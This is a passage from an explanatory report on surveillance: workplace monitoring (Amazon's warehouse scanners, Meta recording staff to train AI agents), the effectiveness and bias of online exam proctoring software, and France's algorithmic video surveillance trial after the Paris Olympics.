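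Online platform workers, who find jobs through websites and apps, report the most monitoring. Shaping Tomorrow summarises a survey of almost 4,000 of them by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority. About 78 per cent said that platforms tracked their time, 67 per cent their communications, and 53 per cent their screens or keystrokes. Platforms manage people they may never meet, so these figures are a poor guide to monitoring in offices and factories.

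The sources disagree about who gets monitored most closely. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers to organise, told Bussewitz that employers tend to test more intrusive methods on workers with the least power in the labour market. In the platform survey, the most skilled tasks had the most intensive management. Hertel-Fernandez found monitoring at all levels of pay and education. These surveys did not follow the same workplaces over time, so Negrón may still be right about who gets the new methods first.

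The surveys are much less useful for testing the entry claim, because they count tools and record managers' views of their effects, which does not establish the reasons employers gave for introducing them. Some employers may never have decided separately to monitor staff, because the monitoring features came with office software they already used. Bussewitz notes that employers adopted much of the technology widely during the coronavirus pandemic, when many managers could no longer see their staff. For those employers, the reason was closer to an emergency than to convenience, even if they now describe the tools as ways to improve productivity.

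### Does performance improve?

In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, although two-thirds also saw major risks, above all unclear accountability. These managers were judging their own decisions, and better information can make them feel better informed without making anybody work better.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples with a total of 23,461 people. It converted each study's result to a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated, then averaged the results, giving larger studies more weight. The average correlation was −0.01 between monitoring and performance and 0.11 between monitoring and stress.

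A correlation r is easier to picture as a gap between two groups. If the monitored and unmonitored groups are the same size, the gap in standard deviations is d = 2r / √(1 − r²). For stress the gap is 0.22, so the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59 per cent of unmonitored workers. The effect on any one person is modest, but it is widespread if two-thirds of a workforce is monitored. For performance the gap is −0.02, which is too small for an employer to notice.

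The pooled average of −0.01 could still hide a small gain. If the standard deviation of output between workers is 20 per cent of the mean, monitoring that raised everybody's output by 2 per cent would give d = 0.1 and r = 0.05, well above the measured −0.01. But a gain of half a per cent would give r of about 0.01, which a pooled average of such varied studies could not reliably distinguish from zero.

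The meta-analysis also measures performance rather than cost. A call centre with 100 agents and eight supervisors, all on the same pay, would save about 2 per cent of its wage bill if monitoring software let six supervisors do the work of eight, even if no agent performed any better. This small efficiency gain is compatible with a zero correlation between monitoring and performance. The company would have to subtract from this saving the price of the software and whatever the extra stress costs in sickness and resignations.

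Some of the studies may also make monitoring look worse than it is. Employers who already have problems with slow or careless work have more reason to start monitoring, so in a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored staff, the software could appear to cause the problems that led employers to use it. Experiments that randomly assign people to be monitored avoid this.

Employers have some control over how staff feel about monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively. The published version found that stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. Openness therefore looks worthwhile, but it does not prevent the rise in stress.

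### Where monitoring does help

Call centres provide some of the better evidence of gains. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) reports two field studies. The first followed employees over time and found that the quality of their calls was higher when they were assessed more often. The second matched monitoring records with information from supervisors and employees in two call centres to look more directly at the supervisors' role.

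The first study compares more and less frequent assessment, but does not compare monitoring with no monitoring. Its result may therefore come more from a supervisor's attention to an employee's calls than from the recording itself. A supervisor who listened to a few calls each week, with the employee's knowledge, might get much of the same benefit from far less data.

Carroll (2006) reached a similar result in a meta-analysis of monitoring used to give feedback, which found that more monitoring went with better performance. Ravid and colleagues included all kinds of monitoring. The two reviews draw on different studies, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that records help when someone uses them to help an employee improve.

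The effect of monitoring should also depend on the task. When the job is packing boxes, the number packed without errors is most of what the employer wants, so a worker who tries to raise that number will usually do the job better. In Duong's appointments, by contrast, the number of patients seen did not reflect whether their medication was right. When a score covers only part of a job, employees have a reason to neglect the rest, and the score can rise while the quality of the work falls.

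Monitoring to prevent theft or accidents is a separate case, because its benefit does not depend on people working faster. A till that logs every refund can expose a cashier who pockets the money, and the log need not cover anything else the cashier does. Hertel-Fernandez's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* includes, among its examples of automated monitoring, trucking companies that use AI cameras to track whether drivers are paying attention. An alarm that wakes a drowsy driver could prevent a fatal crash. The alarm has to sound in the cab within seconds, and it would work equally well if the camera never sent a recording to the office, so the employer would need a reason other than safety to keep the footage.

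### Amazon's scanners

Amazon's French warehouses raise the question of how much detail an employer needs about even simple work. Each employee carries a scanner to record tasks such as shelving or packing an item, and software turns the scans into measures of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. After press reports and employee complaints, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected the company in November 2019. It fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023.

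Amazon said that such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for "safety, quality, and efficiency", according to Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024). The authority did not dispute that the scanners themselves were justified. Its objections, set out in CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), concerned three indicators and the length of time for which Amazon kept the data:

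- The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when an employee scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.
- Amazon kept all the data and the resulting statistics for every employee, including temporary workers, for 31 days.

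The first indicator flagged employees for working too fast, although warehouses are usually pictured as driving people to work faster. Amazon argued that employees who scanned so quickly could not be checking items for damage. The CNIL replied that the company already had plenty of real-time measures to protect quality and safety. It thought the other two indicators could require employees to justify even a very short pause.

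Amazon's managers used the data to help struggling employees, move people between tasks, plan shifts and assess staff each week. The CNIL said real-time data and weekly totals for each employee would be enough for all of this. Storing only the weekly totals would be much less intrusive. An employee who makes 200 scans an hour (an invented but plausible rate) in a 35-hour week generates 28,000 time-stamped records in four weeks, compared with four weekly summaries under the alternative.

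In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The court held that the three indicators were lawful. It found that the scan-speed warning applied to only one of four kinds of task and did not pressure workers to hurry. The idle-time measure excluded pauses of less than ten minutes and did not govern legal breaks, and the latency measure covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks. But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to store every indicator for 31 days.

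The court and the regulator disagreed about how intrusive the measures were, but agreed that the month of detailed data had no proven use. After the fine, Amazon said it would switch off the scan-speed measure and raise the threshold for idle-time alerts from ten to 30 minutes, according to Silicon UK. It may have done so only to satisfy the regulator, but a company that depended heavily on those two measures would have been slower to change them.

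The scanners may still have raised output. The CNIL believed that the constraints on employees contributed directly to Amazon's economic gains and gave it an advantage over competitors. It did not quantify that contribution or separate the gains from tracking parcels from the gains from tracking people. A warehouse has to scan its parcels anyway to know where they are, so the only savings from monitoring come from linking each scan to a named employee.

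### Recording staff to train AI

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would monitor staff for a different purpose, to train AI agents that can do office work on a computer by themselves. Its Model Capability Initiative would record the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of employees in the United States, and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta explained in an internal announcement that models were good at coding but still struggled with ordinary things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Models can learn from recordings that show what was on the screen and what a person did next.

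Meta wanted its employees' work as raw material for software that could take over routine computer work. None of the five kinds of stated reason fits this well, since Meta was not saving employees trouble, checking them for fraud, protecting them, or responding to an emergency or legal duty. The hoped-for gain was not small either, because such software would be worth a great deal. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. He also told an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop.

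Meta employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. Meta had told staff in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, and did so in May. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

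Both the petition and a security failure led Meta to stop the programme. Meta had said it would use the data for nothing else, but in June an engineer discovered that people across the company could access what the software had collected, including private conversations. Meta then suspended the recording. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the recording was still suspended in September, and Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

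Unlike Serco's employees, Meta's had skills that other companies wanted, attention from the press, and a clear reason to object to the purpose of the recording as well as the recording itself. The same software might have met less resistance if a company had presented it as a way to fix slow computers. The acceptance claim would predict this, but one case with so many other differences cannot test it.

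Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back. If volunteers can supply enough examples of people using dropdown menus, the company did not need to record everybody.

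## Why did universities adopt exam monitoring software, and does it catch cheating?

Universities adopted exam monitoring software mostly to stop cheating in at-home exams, which became much more common in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. The software probably deters some cheating, but there is little evidence that it catches students who cheat. In a controlled experiment in the Netherlands, it flagged none of the six students whom researchers had asked to cheat.

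### How online proctoring works

Online proctoring means supervising an exam remotely through the candidate's camera, microphone and screen. Most of the usual steps appear in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio about a university that used two such products, Respondus and Honorlock:

1. The candidate holds an identity card next to their face.
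2. The candidate turns the camera around the room to show that it contains no notes or other people. This is called a room scan.
3. A locked browser stops the candidate from opening other websites or programs.
4. The software records the candidate, and the supplier keeps the recording.
5. The software marks moments that could indicate cheating, such as a missing face, a second face or talking.
6. The lecturer looks at the marked recordings and decides whether anybody cheated.

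Cleveland State let each lecturer choose which tools to use, if any, so a student could face all of these steps in one course and none in another.

The marks usually add up to a score. Proctorio, another product, gives each candidate a suspicion level from 0 to 100, according to Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. The level depends on how heavily the lecturer weights things such as noise, head movements, and copying and pasting. The software also counts "abnormalities", meaning behaviour that differs from the group average. By default, a level of up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high. Lecturers can change the weights even after the exam, which changes who looks suspicious. In the Dutch experiment, the highest level was 51 with the default weights, but 70 when the researchers weighted noise more heavily in the same recordings.

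Reviewing the recordings takes the most staff time. Eindhoven University of Technology recommended that staff always check the fifth of candidates with the highest suspicion levels. In a two-hour exam with 300 candidates, that means 60 recordings, or 120 hours of viewing at normal speed. An exam hall with one invigilator for every 40 candidates would need eight people for two hours, or 16 hours in total. The software therefore saves staff time only if they skip most of the footage. Staff in the Dutch experiment found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the highlights. This is much faster, but they are then likely to miss whatever the software missed.

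### Distance courses and closed exam halls

Before 2020, remote proctoring let universities supervise exams in distance courses without making students travel to a campus, which students often took these courses to avoid. Cleveland State's rules for online courses, published in 2016, recommended remote proctoring, timed tests and questions in random order. They also required a photograph of every online student to prevent impersonation, though the university did not enforce this. Some universities felt pressure from accreditors, the bodies that certify them, to show that they took cheating seriously, according to *The Placebo Effect of Online Proctoring*, a note by the consultancy Encoura. At the time of the note, 28 per cent of students took at least one online class.

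Universities closed their exam halls in 2020. The University of Twente, for example, allowed no group teaching on campus from mid-March to the end of August. In April, a poll by Educause, a non-profit for technology in higher education, found that 54 per cent of institutions were using remote proctoring, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*. Some must have had it before the pandemic, so the poll does not show how many adopted it that spring.

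Lecturers had little time to consider alternatives. KQED's *How do you stop cheating students?* describes panic among teachers who were unfamiliar with online proctoring when remote learning suddenly began. In the survey *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), a nursing lecturer said that if the aim was to be safe in a pandemic, they would use remote proctoring every time. A Dutch appeal court also accepted the emergency as a justification in June 2021, when it rejected the University of Amsterdam student council's challenge to Proctorio because large numbers of students could not enter university buildings for exams. Ad Valvas, the newspaper of another Amsterdam university, commented that the verdict might be different once the crisis was over.

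Some tools stayed in use after in-person exams resumed. Bocconi University adopted Respondus during the pandemic, and its exam privacy policy (Bocconi University, 2025) still lists the Respondus locked browser, now for written exams that students take on their own laptops in a classroom with an instructor present. A locked browser is much less intrusive than a camera in a bedroom, and it meets an ordinary need, since students could otherwise look up answers on their laptops.

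Universities that monitor exams at home chose both to hold them remotely and to monitor them. They held exams remotely first for the convenience of distance students, then because of the emergency, and later partly for convenience again. They monitored them for fairness throughout. When defending their systems, Cleveland State cited the integrity of its tests and Bocconi cited the closure of its halls. Neither relied on cost. A count of stated reasons should therefore list proctoring mainly under fraud control and emergency, which makes it a poor example for the claim that invasive systems are adopted as conveniences. But convenience created much of the need for monitoring, because universities have no reason to watch students in their bedrooms when exams are held in a hall.

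The fairness argument for monitoring exams is serious. Dutch universities from Maastricht to Nijmegen reported cheating in online exams in the first months of the pandemic, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Texting during exams*. Bergmans and colleagues, who are sceptical of the software, agree that a diploma becomes essentially worthless without reliable tests. Honest students lose out if classmates can get the same grade with less work by cheating. Whether fairness justifies the monitoring depends on how much cheating it stops.

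### Six students told to cheat

The University of Twente had decided early on not to rely on proctoring, but its researchers tested Proctorio to inform a debate about adopting it. They recruited and paid 30 volunteers from 720 computer science undergraduates, and gave them a test based on one they had taken in their first year. They asked six to cheat by any technical method they could devise, five to act nervous, and 19 to behave as they would in a real exam. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had done what.

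Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated and none of the 24 who didn't. The staff caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. The researchers, who already knew who had cheated, then looked for settings that would have exposed each cheat. For three of the six, no combination of settings placed the student in the most suspicious fifth, so Eindhoven's rule would not have required a lecturer to review their recordings.

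Six cheats are too few to give a precise detection rate. A system that catches 39 per cent of technically skilled cheats would still miss all six about one time in 20. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the software does not catch most of these cheats, but it does not rule out that it catches a third.

Computer science students are also unusually good at this, and the six could discuss their plans. They had nothing at stake, so they may have looked calmer than real cheats would. Typical students might have done worse against the software. But the researchers asked for technical methods because an earlier, informal test had suggested that the software was also poor at noticing traditional methods.

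Proctorio's spokesperson responded to the study by citing three others. According to Vice, as summarised by the education blogger Stephen Downes, none was a controlled experiment or tried to find out whether the software catches cheats.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor's ratings of about 357 students taking real exams in four science courses at the University of Louisville. The researchers watched 298 of the recordings themselves and found possible cheating in 12. The software had rated four of the 12 (33 per cent) as medium or high priority for review, compared with 18 per cent of all students, and the other eight as low priority. It may therefore do slightly better than picking students at random, though 12 cases are too few to be sure. The researchers could also count only cheating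 visible on camera.

Lecturers disagree about whether monitoring software reduces cheating. Of the 26 in *Educators' Perspectives* who used proctoring, 11 agreed it did, 11 disagreed and four did neither. One who somewhat agreed still thought it caught less than a quarter of cheating.

### Scores fall when somebody watches

Software that catches almost nobody may still deter cheating. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a survey of about 100 students who had taken proctored exams, 63 per cent said that monitoring made them less likely to cheat. People's accounts of their own honesty are not very reliable, so exam scores are a better test. If many students cheat without monitoring, scores should fall when it begins.

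*Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) compared two online courses before and after the university introduced webcam recording for important exams. The table adds results from three other studies that Bergmans and colleagues summarise.

| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, in microeconomics and geography, 2014–2019 | Before and after webcam recording | Scores fell by 10 to 20 per cent |
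| 147 in an online course on medical terminology | Online proctoring or none | Unsupervised students scored 14 per cent higher and took twice as long |
| Microeconomics students taught in a classroom | Live proctor or none | Unsupervised students scored 11 to 15 per cent higher |
| Microeconomics students taught online | Web-based proctor or none | Unsupervised students scored 5 per cent higher in one exam and 0.8 per cent higher in the next |
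| Two groups, in an experiment on webcam proctoring | Webcam proctoring or none | Unsupervised students scored 3 per cent higher and took 30 per cent longer |

Less cheating may not explain all of the fall in scores. The study that found the 3 per cent gap attributed it to the anxiety of being watched. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 students who had taken exams through Proctorio and found that they worried about the software wrongly flagging them. Proctoring may also lead some students to withdraw. In another experiment, 30 per cent of participants withdrew from a proctored test and 19 per cent from an unproctored one, so the people who finished the two tests were not quite comparable.

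Still, if anxiety lowers scores by about 3 per cent, most of a fall of 10 to 20 per cent remains unexplained. Dendir and Maxwell studied courses that had kept the same structure, which makes other explanations less likely. Cheating was probably common in those courses, and the cameras probably prevented much of it.

That benefit need not depend on automated flags. Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo, which helps because people believe it works. They suggest that a live invigilator who watches a small group online, without recording anyone, would deter students equally well. They have not tested this, but it is the right comparison for measuring what the more intrusive system adds. The deterrent may also weaken as students hear that the software rarely catches anybody, while honest students would still be filmed.

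### Who gets flagged

At Louisville, the software flagged students with darker skin far more often than others.

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of the exam in which the software detected a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% |

Students with darker skin made up 11 per cent of the group and received about a third of the flags. Women with darker skin were flagged most often, with 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues found no sign that cheating explained the pattern. None of the 12 students with possible cheating on their recordings was Black, and the share who moved out of view or had background noise did not differ significantly by skin tone.

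Lighting may explain part of the disparity in flags between skin tones. Students with darker and medium skin more often had a lamp or window behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. But the difference in lighting was small, and the software has to work in the rooms students have. A bigger limitation is that the study covers one product at one university in autumn 2020, and the company may have improved the product since. However, *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) also found that exam software flagged some skin tones more readily than others.

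A lecturer can watch the recording and dismiss a flag, so being flagged is not the same as being accused. In *Examining the Examiners*, only 2 per cent of students said the software had accused them of cheating. But students can have problems before any review. When the law student Areeb Khan tried to log in to a practice bar exam, the software displayed the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." He added lights and tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. He suspected that his dark skin was the problem.

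### A bedroom, a fine and a complaint

Students in three countries challenged the software, on three different grounds.

Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State, objected to a room scan before a test in February 2021. He lived with his mother and two siblings, and his bedroom was the only suitable place to take the test. He told the university that he had confidential tax documents out and no time to put them away. He did the scan anyway. It took less than a minute, perhaps as little as ten seconds, but other students could see it.

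The judge held that the room scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by public bodies in the United States, including state universities. He considered the scan itself minimally intrusive, but ruled against the university because of the special protection of the home, the short notice, staff's inconsistent use of scans, and the weak evidence that they worked. Cleveland State offered little argument or evidence that room scans prevent cheating, apart from their possible deterrent effect.

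Cleveland State also argued that room scans were standard industry practice and that students routinely went along with them. Ogletree was the only student who had objected. The judge replied that routine use does not stop people from reasonably expecting privacy at home, and quoted a warning from an older ruling that unconstitutional practices arrive by "silent approaches and slight deviations". His order applied only to Ogletree, so it did not forbid room scans for anyone else.

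Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 in September 2021 after a student complained about its use of Respondus. Students had to consent to the software to take the exam online. They could take it in person instead, but that carried a health risk during the pandemic, and students feared that refusing the software would hurt their grades. The authority concluded that their consent was not free, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines. It also found that Bocconi had explained the system badly, kept the data for 12 months unnecessarily, and unlawfully sent it to the United States. Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*, a law firm's summary, adds that the authority banned further processing of students' biometric data. A court later reduced the fine to €150,000,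 according to Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined*, a guide from a company that sells exam software.

Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, has since ruled that proctoring software processes biometric data if it analyses recordings in a way that identifies a student, even when a person makes the final check, according to the court's summary, *Riservatezza* (2024). The ruling makes it harder for universities to avoid the rules on biometric data by adding a human reviewer. The EU's AI Act also classes software that detects cheating in exams as high-risk.

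Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, complained that the monitoring software Proctorio had trouble recognising her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough grounds to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. The university had not supplied other students' average login times (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). In October 2023 the institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her, but that the university had, in how it handled her complaint. VU Amsterdam apologised and said it would reconsider whether remote exams were wise (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*, 2023).

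The ruling is consistent with the Louisville results. It concerned one student, as VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) notes, while the Louisville study compared averages across groups. Software can flag one group more often on average without causing a particular person's login problem.

### Back to the test centre

Some institutions have also cut back on exam monitoring. Yoder-Himes and colleagues report that some colleges abandoned automated proctoring because of student protests and concerns about fairness and privacy. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with more than 500,000 students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the pandemic so that students could keep qualifying, according to The Accountant. Since March 2026 it has held its regular exam sessions only in test centres, except in countries that have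 none.

ACCA limited remote exams because of cheating, and it did not mention privacy. Its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concerns about security "as technology evolves". PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025) reported that ACCA found online tests too hard to police now that AI makes cheating easier. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), ACCA said AI had pushed the problem to a "tipping point".

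Before chatbots, a candidate who wanted help usually needed a friend who knew the subject or enough time to search for an answer. A chatbot can now answer most exam questions in seconds for almost nothing. Cheating is now more useful and takes less planning, but cameras detect no more than they did before. The studies of scores in the table all predate this change, so they may overstate how much monitoring deters cheating today.

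ACCA could return to in-person exams fairly easily. It has exam centres in more than 90 countries, and says that the vast majority of its students already chose to sit their exams there. It also kept remote exams in every country for one qualification, a diploma in sustainability. A university whose students are spread across a continent would find it harder to return to in-person exams.

Candidates who cannot reach an exam hall because of distance, jobs, children, illness or disability lose most from a retreat from remote exams. Ogletree said that health problems kept him off campus during the pandemic, so a remote test let him continue his degree even though he objected to the scan. VICTVS's *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026) warns of unintended harm from ACCA's decision, though VICTVS, an invigilation company, has an interest in the matter. ACCA says it will support disabled candidates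 in its centres, and VICTVS and Kingsley Napley both report that it may also allow some of them to take exams remotely.

Automated monitoring is also unsuitable for some disabled students. In defending room scans, Cleveland State told the court that some proctoring programs were inappropriate for students with disabilities. Software that compares each student with the group average may flag someone who needs to move, look away or speak during an exam as a possible cheat.

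Most students seem willing to accept proctoring when the alternative is no exam. About three-quarters of the volunteers at Twente thought Proctorio suitable for remote assessment, but they advised the university to prefer exams on campus and monitor only students who could not come. Most students in *Examining the Examiners* also preferred a traditional exam, and most had taken proctored exams because their instructors required it. Monitoring only the students who cannot attend would preserve nearly all of the gain in access and expose far fewer people to the cameras.

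## How often do security or emergencies open the way instead?

Authorities that put intelligent cameras in streets, stations and stadiums usually cite security, and they often have legal backing. This makes it doubtful that most intrusive systems are introduced as conveniences, though that may still be true in schools. Whether security or convenience is the main reason overall depends on whether one counts systems, counts the people they cover, or weighs how intrusive they are.

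### Why fear can do more than convenience

Saving a few minutes may persuade a school to buy an app, but a parliament would need a stronger reason, such as the threat of terrorism, to let a spy agency intercept a country's phone calls. In *Mission Creep*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how the US government defended its spying on Americans by saying that it served only to prevent terrorism, a crime so horrific that it seemed to justify almost any excess.

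Claims that a system improves security are also harder to test than claims that it saves time. Anyone can time a face scan against a roll call, as the teachers in Cascavel in effect did. But there is no way to observe an attack that a camera prevented, so a useless security system can survive longer than a useless time-saver. A parliament can also impose a security system by law, so the authorities do not need to persuade the people it films.

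Fear of ordinary crime can spread a surveillance system without any new law. Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, describes how Garrett Langley, an engineer, complained to the police that thieves broke into cars near his home every weekend. The police said they could do nothing unless he gave them the thieves' number plates. In 2017 he and two university friends founded Flock, which makes cameras that read plates and now has 120,000 of them across the United States. Chatellier attributes this success partly to the cameras' low cost, but above all to the links between them, which amount to a national surveillance system.

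"Security" can cover very different threats. Schneier notes that US courts convicted three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, of violent terrorism offences after they cut through a fence at a weapons plant. A count that puts every system justified by security in one category will combine protection from bombs with protection from trespassers.

### Software for the Paris Olympics

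France's law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympics allowed the authorities to run software on live footage from security cameras and drones. The law limited this to sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and to the transport serving them. The permission was experimental and was due to end on 31 March 2025.

The software looks for events and does not identify anyone, since the rules exclude face recognition. The government's list, reproduced by the French human rights league LDH (2024), has eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in forbidden areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding, and fires. When the software detects one, it alerts an operator, who looks at the picture and decides whether to send somebody.

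Parliament also required an evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation, which had an independent chairman, published it as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The table gives results from the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP, two of the four organisations that ran the software.

| Operator | What the software flagged | Alerts | Correct alerts |
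|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, six events | People in forbidden areas | 893 | 660 (74%) |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned objects | 629 | 206 (33%) |
| RATP, Olympics | People in forbidden areas | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 305 (88%) |

Even correct alerts rarely required anyone to act. RATP's operators passed only 14 of their 1,569 correct Olympic alerts to the security control room. SNCF had 989 alerts during the Olympics and sent staff out three times in response. The Paris police did so once, when someone entered a closed area at the Vaires-sur-Marne rowing and canoeing site.

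Cannes, which used another company's software, had the most trouble. During its film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Operators handled 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. If each took ten seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration, that is about 71 hours of work. Everyone the software detected in restricted areas was a security guard at the festival building. Cannes later reduced false alarms by raising the alarm threshold and choosing its cameras better. Officers made their only on-site check at a Christmas market, where the weapon on screen was a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

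The committee reasonably attributed the low numbers to the police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers who filled the Olympic sites and would usually notice a problem without help. Organisers wanted as little risk as possible, so they preferred people to experimental software. The software was therefore less useful at the Games, which parliament had used to justify it, than at ordinary matches and concerts. It helped most where few people were watching, such as on the large, uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne or along railway tracks at night.

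The committee found that the software had limited but real operational value, because an alert can lead an operator to check a risky situation before anyone has to intervene, and RATP halved its response time after an alert. It also found that the system, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties. But Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, wrote that neither the committee nor members of parliament thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games.

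### Why the experiment is still running

The experiment should have ended in March 2025, but parliament has since extended it twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | The original authorisation ended |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council rejected an extension that parliament had attached to a bill on transport security |
| 20 March 2026 | A law on the 2030 Olympics allowed the experiment until 31 December 2027 |
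| 18 June 2026 | A committee of the lower house deleted a further extension from a public-order bill |
| July 2026 | Parliament passed the bill, known as RIPOST, with an extension to 2030 |
| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law |

The Constitutional Council's objection in 2025 was procedural. It found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, according to a legal submission by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The council had no such objection in August 2026, when it approved almost all of RIPOST, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). By then the law mainly covered other matters, including illegal raves, dangerous stunt driving and repeated drug use. Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) describes it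 as a law against everyday insecurity.

The stated reason for using the software changed from the Paris Olympics and other big events in 2023 to the 2030 Olympics in early 2026. Now the software may also watch buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), an authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it indefinitely while the threat persists. The group calls this a strategy of small steps. It fears that nearly any French town could qualify, since a ministerial order will set the list of buildings and the authorities have already treated Taylor Swift concerts as risky enough.

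Some arguments for continuing the trial rested on its weaknesses. Operators had had only about four months to test the software before the Games, and most events lasted a few days. The committee found that the software became more useful as staff learned to configure it, and stressed the importance of longer tests. A Senate review, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, found the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. In a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, one speaker wanted to continue the experiment so that the next Olympics would not suffer from the same rush, and noted that the dates in the bill did not cover the 2030 Games.

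This is a reasonable argument for testing, but it would apply equally well after any short trial with poor results. *Amendement N°CL513* (Bidi and Faucillon, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion. The two deputies persuaded the committee to delete the extension. They pointed out that the software had mistaken street furniture and homeless people for abandoned luggage, and said that no public or scientific evidence showed that it worked. The government responded with an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore the extension.

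This technology reached France before the Olympics. Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had bought systems for "safe city" projects before 2023, and SNCF and RATP had programmes of their own. Companies had been selling the software while its legal status was uncertain. The Games gave parliament an occasion to pass a law, which provided the authorities with a legal basis that earlier buyers had lacked.

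Efficiency also plays a part. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. With 50 operators, each would have 1,400 cameras, far more than anyone can follow. The software saves operators' attention, much as a face scan is meant to save a teacher's, and it can reduce delays by spotting people on the tracks. These savings are useful, but the government could not easily have passed a law by citing them alone.

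### When the law requires a scan

Some institutions scan faces because the law requires it. Brazilian football clubs collect biometric data from fans, including children, to control entry to stadiums. According to ANPD, they do so to meet obligations under the country's General Sports Law of June 2023. The clubs can truthfully give legal duty as their reason, but a count based on their statements would not show why lawmakers wanted the scans.

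A legal duty also affects acceptance. Brazil's data protection law normally requires an organisation to get specific consent before processing biometric data, but not when the processing is indispensable to meeting a legal obligation. In that case, a fan who dislikes the scan can do little except skip the match.

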